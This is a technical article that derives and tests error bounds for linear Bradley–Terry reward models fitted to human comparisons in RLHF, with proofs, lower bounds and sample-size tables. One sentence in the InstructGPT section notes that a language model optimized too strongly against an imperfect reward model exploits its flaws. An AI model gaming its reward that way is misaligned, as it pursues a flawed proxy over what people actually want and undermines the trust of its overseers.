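# Error bounds for linear Bradley–Terry reward models learned from human comparisons

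## From human choices to a logistic regression

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of its answers. It suits goals such as helpfulness that nobody can write down as a formula, because people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they can't specify what a good answer is. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. It is now one part of post-training, along with fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable results, as Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

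A finite number of choices determines the scores only approximately. An error bound guarantees that, after n comparisons, the fitted reward is within a stated distance of the true one, except with some small probability δ. The theory is simplest when the score is a weighted sum of known features, because fitting the reward is then a logistic regression, and statisticians understand its errors well.

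### What people compare, and what the comparisons are for

The standard recipe comes from InstructGPT, OpenAI's family of models built from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the developers fine-tuned GPT-3 on those answers. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine model responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the developers split the rankings into pairs and fitted a reward model to them. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the fine-tuned model to increase the reward its responses earned, minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is needed because the reward model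 is imperfect, and a language model optimized too strongly against it ends up exploiting the imperfections.

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the language model is a policy, written π(y|x): the probability of giving response y to prompt x. The reward is r(x,y). (Some later methods, direct preference optimization above all, fit the policy to the choices without a separate reward model.)

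*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes an example from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on the answers of many language models. A person asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that a recent source is worth checking. The person chose GPT-4's answer. The reward model receives only the prompt, the two responses and the choice. These do not show how much better the chosen answer was, or whether the person liked the correct name, the caution or simply the greater length.

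### The Bradley–Terry probability

People also disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a model of their choices has to deal in probabilities. The usual one goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952. Each item has a positive strength p, and item i beats item j with probability p_i/(p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward, p = exp(r), turns this into

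P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

The reward difference is therefore the log odds of winning. A difference of 0 gives a 50% chance of winning, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Suppose that all the InstructGPT pairs had been equally hard and that all contractors had shared one reward. If each contractor independently picks the higher-reward response with probability p, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 72.6% then gives p of about 0.84, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.6 and means that about 16% of labels would favor the lower-reward response. These figures are rough because real pairs vary in difficulty. The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model to whole rankings.

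Now suppose the reward is linear, so that r(x,y) = ⟨θ*, φ(x,y)⟩. The feature vector φ(x,y) is a known, fixed list of d numbers describing the response in its context, and θ* is the unknown vector of d weights. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) sets up the problem in this form and also assumes that every feature vector has Euclidean norm at most L and that θ* has norm at most B. The rewards of two responses then differ by at most 2LB, which keeps every choice probability away from 0 and 1.

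Take the features of one response minus those of the other and call the result z = φ(x,y₁) − φ(x,y₂). The reward difference is ⟨θ*, z⟩, and the first response wins with probability σ(⟨θ*, z⟩). Let o_i equal 1 if the first response won the i-th comparison and 0 if it lost. With independent labels, the maximum-likelihood estimate (MLE) θ̂ is the θ that minimizes

ℓ(θ) = −(1/n) Σ_i [ o_i log σ(⟨θ, z_i⟩) + (1 − o_i) log(1 − σ(⟨θ, z_i⟩)) ].

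This is the loss of a logistic regression with z as the covariates, the choice as the outcome, and no intercept. An intercept would favor whichever response comes first in the subtraction, which the Bradley–Terry model does not do. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) omits a constant from the reward because it would cancel in the difference. This approach predates language models. Springall made ability a linear function of features in 1973, and Bockenholt treated Bradley–Terry as a special logistic regression in 1988, according to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024).

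Suppose we score the answers to the South African question on two invented features, correctness and length. The Ramaphosa answer has features (0.8, 0.6) and the Zuma answer has (0.1, 0.1), so their difference is z = (0.7, 0.5). Let θ = (2, −0.5), meaning that people care about correctness and mildly dislike length. Then ⟨θ, z⟩ = 1.4 − 0.25 = 1.15, and σ(1.15) is about 0.76, so the Zuma answer would still win about one comparison in four. The label adds 0.28 to the (unaveraged) loss if the Ramaphosa answer wins and 1.43 if the Zuma answer does, so a surprising choice affects the estimate more than an expected one.

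### Where fixed features come from

A real reward model gets its features from a language model rather than from a handwritten list of qualities such as correctness. A language model turns text into a long vector of numbers, its last hidden state, and a final layer uses that vector to predict the next word. If we remove the final layer and feed in the prompt and response together, the hidden state at the last token can serve as φ(x,y), and a linear "head" with weights θ turns it into the reward. The dimension d is the width of the network. Liu and colleagues list 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B, 5,120 for LLaMA 13B, 8,192 for LLaMA 70B and 12,288 for GPT-3.

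The number of features can be larger still. In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) joined hidden states from six layers, which gave 30,720 features for a 4-billion-parameter model and 49,152 for an 8-billion-parameter model. However, they trained their linear heads on scores assigned by other AI models, not on comparisons.

In practice, reward-model training usually updates the features as well as the head. *CRISP* (2026), for example, trains a reward model for cultural propriety with a linear head on the last token's hidden state, and uses the Bradley–Terry loss to train both the head and the whole network beneath it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT did the same, but they fix the features φ to keep the analysis simple.

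If no weighting of the features reproduces what people want, the fitted reward will have an error that more comparisons cannot remove. *OR Else* (2026) kept a Llama network with 2,048 features frozen and trained only a head on 8,000 pairs. The head was a small neural network, and so more flexible than a linear one, but the reward model predicted only 60–61% of the choices correctly on the same pairs it had trained on. One small, compressed network is little evidence about frozen features in general, but the result is a reason to test the linearity assumption. The theory also takes φ as fixed before the labels are collected, so the bound does not hold as stated if the same comparisons are used to shape the features and then fit the head.

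### What no number of comparisons can reveal

The loss contains only differences between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so adding any amount c(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x leaves the likelihood unchanged, even if the amount varies from prompt to prompt. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) give the full argument in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. A reward of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and scores for responses to different prompts are not comparable. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the reward so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged 0. Such shifts do not change which response to a prompt is best, because they affect all of its responses equally.

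The other gap comes from the data and can be harmful. In the earlier example, z = (0.7, 0.5), the weights (2, −0.5) give a reward difference of 1.15. The weights (0, 2.3) give the same difference, but they describe people who like long answers and do not care whether they are correct. Even a million judgments of this one pair could not distinguish the two sets of weights. In general, θ and θ + u fit equally well whenever ⟨u, z_i⟩ = 0 for every comparison i in the data.

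Zhu and colleagues give an even simpler example, with one prompt and two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The difference between these features is (0, 1) up to sign, so comparisons of the two responses give no information about the first weight. That weight doesn't matter as long as the policy chooses only between these two responses. But if a third response with features (0, 0) becomes available, whether it is better than (1, 0) depends only on the first weight, which the data can't determine.

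The older theory, in which each item has its own separate score, needs a similar condition. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, require that the comparisons link all items into one connected network, and they remove the remaining shift by making the scores sum to zero. Zhu and colleagues carry that constraint over to the entries of θ. This is a harmless convention when there is one feature per item, but it is a real assumption when the features are a neural network's hidden states, because the sum of the weights has no special meaning there. In the example with (1, 1) and (1, 0), it would set the first weight to minus the second, although none of the human choices support that.

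### Four things "error" can mean

One matrix records which directions the comparisons vary, and how much:

Σ_D = (1/n) Σ_i z_i z_iᵀ.

The matrix Σ_D is called the data covariance, although it averages the products without first subtracting the mean. If the two options in every comparison do not differ along a direction u, then uᵀ Σ_D u = 0. The data-covariance norm √(Δᵀ Σ_D Δ) measures the error Δ = θ̂ − θ*.

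A small data set shows why the choice of measure matters. Let the true weights again be (2, −0.5), and suppose people judge 1,000 pairs. In 990 of them the responses differ only in correctness, with z = (1, 0), and the more correct one wins 882 times. In the other 10 they differ only in length, with z = (0, 1), and the longer one happens to win 6 times. Because the responses in each pair differ in only one feature, the estimated weight on each feature is the logarithm of wins over losses. This gives θ̂ = (log(882/108), log(6/4)), or about (2.10, 0.41). The estimated weight on correctness is close to the true one, but the estimated weight on length has the wrong sign.

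| Error | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| In the parameter vector | ‖θ̂ − θ*‖₂, the ordinary distance | 0.91 |
| In the data-covariance norm | √(Δᵀ Σ_D Δ) | 0.13 |
| In one predicted reward difference | the absolute value of ⟨Δ, v⟩, where v is the feature difference of the two responses in question | 0.10 if they differ by one unit of correctness, 0.91 if by one unit of length |
| In the value of the policy (suboptimality) | value of the best policy minus value of the learned one, both under the true reward | 0 on prompts where responses differ by one unit of correctness, 0.5 where they differ by one unit of length |

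The last row is for a policy that always picks the response with the highest estimated reward. Between two equally correct answers, it picks the longer one, whose true reward is lower by 0.5. If future prompts resemble the data, this happens one time in a hundred and lowers the average true reward by 0.005. If most future prompts offer equally correct answers of different lengths, the average loss is close to 0.5. Developers ultimately care about this fourth error, which depends on the responses available to the policy as well as on θ̂. It also depends on whether "value" means expected reward alone or expected reward minus the Kullback–Leibler penalty.

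Theorems nevertheless tend to start from the second error. Δᵀ Σ_D Δ is the average of ⟨Δ, z_i⟩² over the comparisons, so the norm is the typical size (the root mean square) of the mistake in the reward difference, taken over the pairs that people judged. Labels can correct θ̂ only through those reward differences. The more labels bear on a mistake, the more it adds to the norm, and a mistake that no label bears on adds nothing. This is why one can bound the norm without assuming that the data are well spread. Shah and colleagues call it a natural metric for the same reason and connect it to the risk in predicting the outcome of a new comparison. In their setting, the bound on the ordinary distance depends on which items people compared with which, but the bound on this error does not. The same property is also a weakness, because an error of 0.13 looks like a good fit even though the length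 weight has the wrong sign.

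## Deriving the error bound for the maximum-likelihood estimate

In the data-covariance norm, the error of the MLE is at most of order √(d/n), whichever pairs people happened to judge. Zhu and colleagues prove this in a form that also takes in directions the data miss. Pick any λ > 0, write A = Σ_D + λI, where I is the identity matrix, and let ‖v‖_A = √(vᵀAv). The estimate θ̂ minimizes the loss over all parameters of norm at most B. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

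‖θ̂ − θ*‖_A ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB² ).

C is a universal constant, meaning it is the same for every data set. Zhu and colleagues leave it unspecified, but the steps below give 2√2, or about 2.8. The squared norm on the left is ΔᵀΣ_DΔ + λ‖Δ‖₂², where Δ = θ̂ − θ* as before. This is at least the squared data-covariance norm, so the bound holds for that norm too.

On the right-hand side of the bound, quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the square root of the first term. The dimension d counts the directions in which noisy labels can push the estimate. With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, lowering δ from 5% to 0.1% hardly changes the bound, because log(1/δ) rises only from 3.0 to 6.9. The term λB² is there because the bound also covers the directions that the comparisons miss, where we know only that the weights are bounded.

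That leaves γ, the curvature constant. The slope of the logistic function is σ′(u) = σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) = 1/(2 + e^u + e^(−u)). It is 1/4 at u = 0 and shrinks roughly like e^(−|u|). The constant γ is the smallest slope over the allowed reward differences:

γ = 1/(2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB)).

It appears because labels carry information about probabilities, while the bound concerns rewards. Raising a reward difference from 0 to 1 moves the chance of winning from 50% to 73%, which takes only a modest number of labels to detect. Raising it from 5 to 6 moves the chance from 99.3% to 99.8%, which takes a great many. The bound must therefore assume some limit on the rewards. Shah and colleagues show that the worst-case error of any estimator grows without limit if the true scores can be arbitrarily large.

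### The proof in five steps

Let g = ∇ℓ(θ*) be the gradient of the averaged loss at the true parameter. With infinitely many labels, g would be zero. The proof shows that g is small with n labels, and that a small g implies that θ̂ is close to θ*.

Step 1: the loss curves upward wherever the data vary. Its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, is

∇²ℓ(θ) = (1/n) Σ_i σ′(⟨θ, z_i⟩) z_i z_iᵀ.

The labels have dropped out of this expression. For every allowed θ, ⟨θ, z_i⟩ lies between −2LB and 2LB, so every slope is at least γ. Hence vᵀ∇²ℓ(θ)v ≥ γ vᵀΣ_D v for every vector v. This holds along the whole segment from θ* to θ̂, because the ball of radius B is convex. Taylor's theorem then gives

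ℓ(θ̂) − ℓ(θ*) − ⟨g, Δ⟩ ≥ (γ/2) ΔᵀΣ_DΔ.

Step 2: θ̂ fits at least as well as the truth. Since θ* is one of the allowed parameters, ℓ(θ̂) ≤ ℓ(θ*), and the previous line becomes

(γ/2) ΔᵀΣ_DΔ ≤ −⟨g, Δ⟩.

Zhu and colleagues omit the factor 1/2, which affects only C. For an exact minimizer, their stronger inequality still holds because the loss cannot fall as one moves from θ̂ towards θ*.

Step 3: split the inner product. Since ⟨g, Δ⟩ = ⟨A^(−1/2)g, A^(1/2)Δ⟩, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

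−⟨g, Δ⟩ ≤ ‖g‖_{A⁻¹} ‖Δ‖_A.

One norm uses A and the other uses its inverse, which exists because λ > 0. The error now appears in the same norm on both sides (up to the λ term), and we still need to bound ‖g‖_{A⁻¹}.

Step 4: the gradient is an average of noise. Differentiating the loss gives

g = −(1/n) Σ_i V_i z_i, with V_i = o_i − σ(⟨θ*, z_i⟩).

V_i is the surprise in the i-th label, the outcome minus its true probability. It has mean zero and lies in an interval of length 1. Given the compared pairs, the surprises are independent of one another. Let X be the n × d matrix with rows z_i, and let V be the vector of surprises. Then

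‖g‖²_{A⁻¹} = VᵀMV, with M = (1/n²) X A⁻¹ Xᵀ.

If Σ_D has eigenvalues s_1, …, s_d, the nonzero eigenvalues of M are s_j/(n(s_j + λ)), one for each positive s_j. There are at most d of them, each below 1/n. So the trace of M is at most d/n, the trace of M² is at most d/n², and the operator norm of M (its largest eigenvalue) is at most 1/n.

A quadratic form in independent noise stays close to its mean when these three quantities are small. Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2011), in *A tail inequality for quadratic forms of subgaussian random vectors*, prove this with explicit constants for sub-Gaussian noise, meaning noise whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with some variance τ². With probability at least 1 − e^(−t),

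VᵀMV ≤ τ² ( tr(M) + 2√(t·tr(M²)) + 2t‖M‖ ).

A mean-zero variable confined to an interval of length 1 qualifies with τ² = 1/4, by a standard result known as Hoeffding's lemma. (Zhu and colleagues use the cruder value 1.) Setting t = log(1/δ) gives

‖g‖²_{A⁻¹} ≤ (d + 2√(d log(1/δ)) + 2 log(1/δ))/(4n) ≤ 3(d + log(1/δ))/(4n).

Step 5: solve a quadratic inequality. Add (γ/2)λ‖Δ‖₂² to both sides of the inequality from step 2, so that the left side becomes (γ/2)‖Δ‖²_A. Both θ̂ and θ* lie in the ball of radius B, so ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ 2B and the added term is at most 2γλB². Writing u for ‖Δ‖_A and G for ‖g‖_{A⁻¹}, we have

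(γ/2)u² ≤ Gu + 2γλB², and therefore u ≤ 2G/γ + 2B√λ.

Inserting step 4 yields

‖Δ‖_A ≤ (√3/γ) √((d + log(1/δ))/n) + 2B√λ.

Since (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b², this implies the bound as first stated, with C = 2√2. The two-part form is easier to read and slightly sharper. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, derive the same two terms, 2G/γ and 2B√λ, for a harder problem in which the features contain errors.

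### Why no eigenvalue of the data covariance appears

Poorly spread comparisons don't make the bound worse, and the 1,000 judgments from the earlier example show why. The true weights predict about 872 wins for the more correct response and about 3.8 for the longer one, while the actual counts were 882 and 6. Dividing the differences by n gives gradient components of size 0.010 for correctness and 0.0022 for length, so the correctness component dominates the gradient's Euclidean norm.

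With λ close to 0, however, step 4 divides the squares by the eigenvalues of Σ_D, which are 0.99 and 0.01. The results are about 0.0001 for correctness and 0.0005 for length, so length contributes five times as much. This weighting is fair because ten extra wins in 990 comparisons is about one standard deviation of chance variation, while 2.2 extra wins in 10 is about one and a half.

The gradient along the j-th eigenvector has variance at most s_j/(4n), and the norm divides this by s_j + λ, so the result is below 1/(4n) however small s_j is. A small s_j means the loss has little curvature in that direction, but the gradient also has little noise there, and the two effects cancel in this norm. A direction with s_j = 0 adds no noise, so the rank of Σ_D can replace d in the bound. If the last hidden states of a language model vary in only a few hundred directions, the bound depends on that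 number instead of the full dimension d.

The cancellation is specific to this norm. Shah and colleagues' bound on the squared ordinary distance, by contrast, has the smallest nonzero eigenvalue in its denominator.

### The range must be 2LB

Zhu and colleagues state the lemma with γ = 1/(2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB)), but the exponents should be 2LB and −2LB, as in their proof. The difference in reward between two responses reaches 2LB when θ* has norm B, one response has features of length L pointing along θ*, and the other has the opposite features.

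Other statements are consistent with the proof. Zhu and colleagues use 2LB in their theorem on rankings split into pairs, whose estimator is the same as this one when each ranking contains two responses. Shah and colleagues require the curvature condition to hold on the doubled range, as do Zolnouri and Cayci.

With LB = 1, the correct γ is 0.105 but the printed formula gives 0.197, so the printed version understates the first part of the error bound by a factor of 1.9. With LB = 3, the values are 0.0025 and 0.045 respectively, and the factor is 18.

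### The conditions and where each one enters

| Condition | Use in the proof |
|---|---|
| The features are fixed and known, and the reward is linear in them | Step 1: the Hessian is a weighted average of the matrices z zᵀ. Step 4: the matrix M does not depend on the labels |
| The Bradley–Terry model with parameter θ* generates the choices | Step 4: every surprise V_i has mean zero |
| Features have norm at most L, and θ* and θ̂ have norm at most B | Step 1: γ is positive. Step 2: θ* is among the allowed parameters. Step 5: ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ 2B |
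| Labels are independent given the compared pairs | Step 4: the tail inequality applies |

The proof treats the pairs as fixed and only the labels as random, so the pairs need not be a random sample. They also need not cover the feature space, and the proof does not use the constraint that the entries of θ sum to zero.

The conditions that do appear are demanding, and violating one can leave an error that remains however many labels are collected. If the Bradley–Terry probability is wrong for some pairs, the surprises on those pairs have a nonzero mean, which averaging does not cancel. If the reward is a smooth but nonlinear function of θ, Zhu and colleagues obtain a similar bound with an extra term that does not shrink as n grows. They leave open how to remove this term.

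Zolnouri and Cayci study a case where the first condition fails because the features depend on a hidden state, such as what a user believes or wants, which the learner has to infer with an imperfect model. Their bound has one part that falls as 1/√n and another that depends on the error in the inferred states. Once the second part dominates, it is better to spend money on improving the features than on collecting more labels.

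Independence is the condition a labelling project is most likely to break unnoticed. If a tired annotator judges a hundred pairs by length alone, the resulting errors are related. Choosing each new pair based on earlier labels also breaks step 4, because the pairs then carry information about the labels, and the proof needs a different tail inequality.

### Choosing λ, and stopping the optimizer early

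The parameter λ only sets the norm in which we state the error. It does not affect the fitting, because θ̂ minimizes the loss over the ball without a ridge penalty. We can choose λ after seeing which pairs people compared, but not after seeing their labels, because the probability in step 4 is for one fixed matrix M.

Zhu and colleagues suggest λ = (d + log(1/δ))/(B²γ²n), which makes the two terms under the root equal, so the right side is only √2 times what it would be without the λ term. The resulting bound is not always informative. For the 768 features of the smallest GPT-2, with L = B = 1, δ = 5% and 33,000 independent comparisons, the formula gives λ of about 2.1, while the eigenvalues of Σ_D sum to at most 4. λ is therefore larger than nearly all of the eigenvalues, and the norm is close to a multiple of the ordinary Euclidean norm. A smaller λ lowers the right side and brings the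 norm closer to the data-covariance norm, but the bound then constrains the error less in directions that the data miss.

For the data-covariance norm alone, no λ is needed. The gradient is a combination of the vectors z_i, so it has no component in a direction that the data miss, and letting λ shrink to zero in step 5 leaves

√(ΔᵀΣ_DΔ) ≤ (√3/γ) √((d + log(1/δ))/n),

even when Σ_D has no inverse. The inverse matters later, when the bound has to be turned into a statement about a particular reward difference. Zhu and colleagues allow λ = 0 for that purpose if Σ_D is invertible, or if no allowed parameter has a component in the missed directions. The conditions that Shah and colleagues place on separate scores ensure the second of these.

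Real optimizers also stop before they reach the exact minimum. Suppose the averaged loss at θ̂ is within ε of the lowest value in the ball. Step 2 then gains ε on its right side, and step 5 becomes

‖Δ‖_A ≤ 2G/γ + √(4λB² + 2ε/γ).

Zhu and colleagues mention an additive ε, which is correct for the inequality between losses. In the final bound, ε is divided by γ and appears under a square root, so it loosens the bound more than an additive ε would. To keep this term from dominating, ε should be at most of order (d + log(1/δ))/(γn) for the averaged loss. Zhu and colleagues write the loss as a sum in places, and the tolerance for the summed loss is n times larger.

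### Earlier versions of the argument

Before RLHF was used for language models, Shah and colleagues carried out the same steps for items that each have their own score. In their setting, each z_i has one entry equal to 1, one equal to −1 and zeros elsewhere, and Σ_D is the Laplacian matrix of the graph that links compared items. Zhu and colleagues later replaced these vectors with arbitrary feature differences.

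They also improved the dependence on δ. In Shah and colleagues' high-probability bound, the squared error is proportional to d·log(1/δ)/n. The quadratic-form inequality in step 4 replaces the product d·log(1/δ) with the sum d + log(1/δ). For d = 4,096 and δ = 1%, the product is about 18,900 and the sum is about 4,100. The order in d and n is unchanged, and it matches Shah and colleagues' lower bound for separate scores.

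A second line of work comes from bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks an action and observes noisy feedback. In a logistic bandit, the feedback is a yes or no whose log odds are linear in the features, and in a dueling bandit, it is the winner of a comparison. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Faury and colleagues on logistic bandits and *Dueling RL* (2021) for similar bounds. Those bounds have extra logarithmic factors from a union bound, which Zhu and colleagues do not need for a single fixed data set. Zolnouri and Cayci use a bandit-style inequality on fixed data, and their bound replaces the d in step 4 with d times a logarithm that grows as λ shrinks.

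People can also compare whole trajectories, such as two long conversations. The same five-step derivation applies, with z now the difference between the two trajectories' summed features. If each trajectory has T steps, the reward difference can reach 2TLB, so 2TLB replaces 2LB in γ.

### When the candidates are a finite list

Many recent papers drop linearity and assume instead that the true reward is one of N candidate functions fixed in advance. The MLE is the candidate under which the observed choices are most probable. Let D_i be the error in its reward difference on the i-th pair, that is, the estimated difference minus the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ,

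(1/n) Σ_i D_i² ≤ 2 log(N/δ)/(γ²n).

For linear rewards, the left side equals the squared data-covariance norm, so this is the same kind of bound with log N in place of d. If a developer has 1,000 candidate reward models and sets δ = 5%, log(N/δ) is about 9.9, however many parameters each model has. But the list of candidates must contain the true reward and must be drawn up without using the labels.

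The proof compares likelihoods instead of expanding the loss. For each candidate, the likelihood ratio is the probability it assigns to all the labels divided by the probability the true reward assigns to them. The expected square root of this ratio is a product with one factor, 1 − H_i²/2, per comparison, where H_i is the Hellinger distance between the two predictions for that pair. This product is small for a candidate that is wrong on many pairs, so by Markov's inequality such a candidate is unlikely to fit the labels as well as the true reward. A union bound over all N candidates adds log N. The maximum-likelihood estimate fits at least as well as the true reward, so with probability at least 1 − δ its squared Hellinger distances sum to at most 2 log(N/δ). The error in a predicted probability is at most the Hellinger distance, and dividing it by the smallest slope γ bounds the error in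 the reward difference.

In this version, the estimated probabilities of people's choices converge at a rate that does not depend on γ. γ enters only at the last step, when we translate those probabilities back into rewards, and this step accounts for the entire exponential penalty.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) both rely on this bound for rewards between 0 and 1. Both print the constant 2e, about 5.4, in front of log(N/δ) in the bound on the summed squared errors, but their argument gives (2e)², about 30. They bound the slope below by 1/(2e), and converting squared probability errors to squared reward errors requires dividing by the square of that bound. The order log(N/δ)/(γ²n) is unaffected, but a sample size computed from the printed constant would be too small. Both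 papers also bound the average squared error on new pairs drawn in the same way as the old ones, which the linear proof above does not do. This adds another term of the same order.

An ε-net reduces a continuous set of rewards to a finite list, chosen so that every parameter lies within ε of a point on the list. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) uses one for a model whose parameter is a matrix. For the linear reward, (1 + 2B/ε)^d points are enough to cover the ball of radius B, so log N is at most d·log(1 + 2B/ε), which is about 7.6d when B = 1 and ε = 0.001. This bound multiplies the dimension by a logarithmic factor that the direct proof avoids, which is a reason to prefer the direct proof when the reward is linear.

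## How tight the bound is and how many comparisons it asks for

No estimation method can improve on the order √(d/n), so the bound scales correctly with the number of features d and the number of comparisons n. However, its constants are much too large. For a reward with 4,096 features, they raise the number of comparisons required from roughly two to four million to at least 37 million, and even the lower figures can be too high.

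### Why no estimator does better than d/n

Shah and colleagues prove a minimax lower bound, meaning that for every estimator, some allowed parameter makes the expected squared error in the data-covariance norm at least a constant times d/n. The proof uses many parameters that are far apart in this norm but produce nearly the same labels. It applies to items with separate scores. Zhu and colleagues point out that a similar argument covers general features, but they don't write it out.

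The construction starts with M strings of d zeros and ones, where every two strings differ in at least 1% of their positions. A result from coding theory allows M to be about e^(0.3d). Each string defines a parameter whose coordinates along the eigenvectors of Σ_D are the string's entries, each divided by the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue and multiplied by ρ/√d. The division makes poorly covered directions count as much as well covered ones. The squared distance between any two parameters in the Σ_D norm is then between ρ²/100 and ρ².

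Now compare the labels that two of these parameters, θ and θ′, would produce. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the i-th comparison adds at most ⟨θ − θ′, z_i⟩²/8 to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two label distributions, because the slope of the logistic function never exceeds 1/4. Summing over the n comparisons gives

KL ≤ (n/8) (θ − θ′)ᵀΣ_D(θ − θ′) ≤ nρ²/8.

Fano's inequality converts this into a limit on guessing. Anyone who tries to tell from the labels which of the M parameters produced them is wrong with probability at least

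1 − (nρ²/8 + log 2)/log M.

With ρ² = d/n, this is about 0.58 when d is large. An estimator whose error was much smaller than the distances between the parameters would identify the right one nearly every time, so no such estimator exists. The expected squared error is therefore at least of order d/n. The M parameters must also fit inside the ball of radius B, which requires n to be at least of order tr(Σ_D⁻¹)/B². If Σ_D has no inverse, its rank replaces d.

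The upper and lower bounds therefore agree on d and n, but not on the constants. This construction gives a constant below 0.01, whereas the actual large-sample constant is at least 4. They also disagree on γ. The upper bound on the squared error contains 1/γ², which is about 91 for LB = 1 and about 160,000 for LB = 3. The lower bound just derived contains no γ at all. (Shah and colleagues' version has an extra factor of 4γ, because they bound the divergence in a way that also covers other choice models.)

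### The error in large samples

The large-sample error shows which power of γ is right. Hold d fixed, let n grow, and suppose θ* lies inside the ball. The gradient of the loss is zero at θ̂, so a Taylor expansion around θ* gives 0 ≈ g + 𝓘Δ, where

𝓘 = (1/n) Σ_i σ′(⟨θ*, z_i⟩) z_i z_iᵀ

is the Fisher information per comparison. Hence Δ ≈ −𝓘⁻¹g. A label with winning probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is exactly the slope σ′(⟨θ*, z_i⟩). The covariance of g is therefore 𝓘/n, that of Δ is approximately 𝓘⁻¹/n, and

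E[ΔᵀΣ_DΔ] ≈ tr(Σ_D 𝓘⁻¹)/n.

Every slope lies between γ and 1/4, so this error lies between 4d/n and d/(γn). It is close to 4d/n when the compared responses have nearly equal rewards, and reaches d/(γn) only if the rewards in every pair differ by as much as the model allows.

The worst case thus has a factor of 1/γ rather than 1/γ². When one item in a pair is strongly favored, the pair adds little curvature to the loss, but its label is predictable and so adds little noise. The finite-sample proof combines the smallest curvature, γ, with the largest noise variance, 1/4, although no single pair has both.

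The large-sample error in predicted probabilities does not depend on γ. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, recall the classical result that 2n times the excess log loss on new data converges to a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom. The average excess loss is then about d/(2n), whatever the size of the rewards. How soon this formula becomes accurate depends on the covariates, and so partly on which pairs people compare. Chardon and colleagues review an earlier guarantee for a broad class of covariates, with a penalty that grows exponentially with the norm of θ*, and another for Gaussian covariates, with a penalty that grows only as the cube of the norm. They also report that some exponential dependence is unavoidable for the broad class.

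### A sample-size calculation

Suppose the reward model uses the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B and L = B = 1, so γ is about 0.105. We want an error of 0.1 in the data-covariance norm, with δ = 5% where the formula includes a failure probability.

| Formula | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| Explicit finite-sample bound, (√3/γ)√((d + log(1/δ))/n) | 112 million |
| The same bound with C = 1 in place of √3 | 37 million |
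| The same proof for an exact minimizer, without rounding up | 9.8 million |
| Large-sample error, most lopsided pairs, d/(γn) | 3.9 million |
| Large-sample error, evenly matched pairs, 4d/n | 1.6 million |

The choice C = 1 is a convention, and for an exact minimizer the proof gives a tighter bound. The error is then at most ‖g‖/γ, with ‖g‖ measured in the inverse norm, and keeping the original tail terms gives 9.8 million comparisons. Removing the mismatch between noise and curvature, a factor of 1/(4γ) or about 2.4, reduces this to 3.9 million. Removing the assumption that every pair is lopsided, another factor of 2.4, reduces it to 1.6 million. The last two rows concern the average squared error, but with this many features the error varies little between data sets, so requiring 95% probability in the last row adds only about 4%.

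None of these figures is a minimum for building a useful reward model. Because the features have norm at most 1, the eigenvalues of Σ_D sum to at most 4. If all 4,096 were equal, each would be at most 0.001, and any two parameters in the unit ball would be within 0.0625 of each other in the data-covariance norm. Any guess in the unit ball would then meet the target of 0.1 without any labels, because the true reward differences would typically be no larger than 0.03. An error of 0.1 is informative only if the typical true difference, √(θ*ᵀΣ_Dθ*), is much larger. With L = B = 1, that requires much of the variance to lie in a few directions, which leaves little for the thousands of others.

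The calculation can also run in reverse, from the number of comparisons to the error. *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* (2026) uses a public set of 140,000 human comparisons from LMArena, a site where people choose between the answers of two language models. With that many independent labels and 4,096 features, the large-sample formulas give a typical error between 0.34 and 0.53. For an evenly matched pair, an error of 0.34 shifts the predicted chance of winning by about 8 percentage points. That is too much for judging pairs with similar rewards, but it would seldom reverse the predicted preference when the rewards differ by 1.6, the rough figure that the InstructGPT contractors' agreement rate implied.

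Estimation noise may not be the largest problem. In *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing*, the winning probabilities derived from a published reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, had a mean squared error of 0.337 against the human choices. Predicting 50% every time would have given 0.25. Label noise can account for at most 0.25, so the probabilities themselves must have had a root-mean-square error of at least 29 percentage points. A sample-size formula that assumes a correct model doesn't account for this kind of error.

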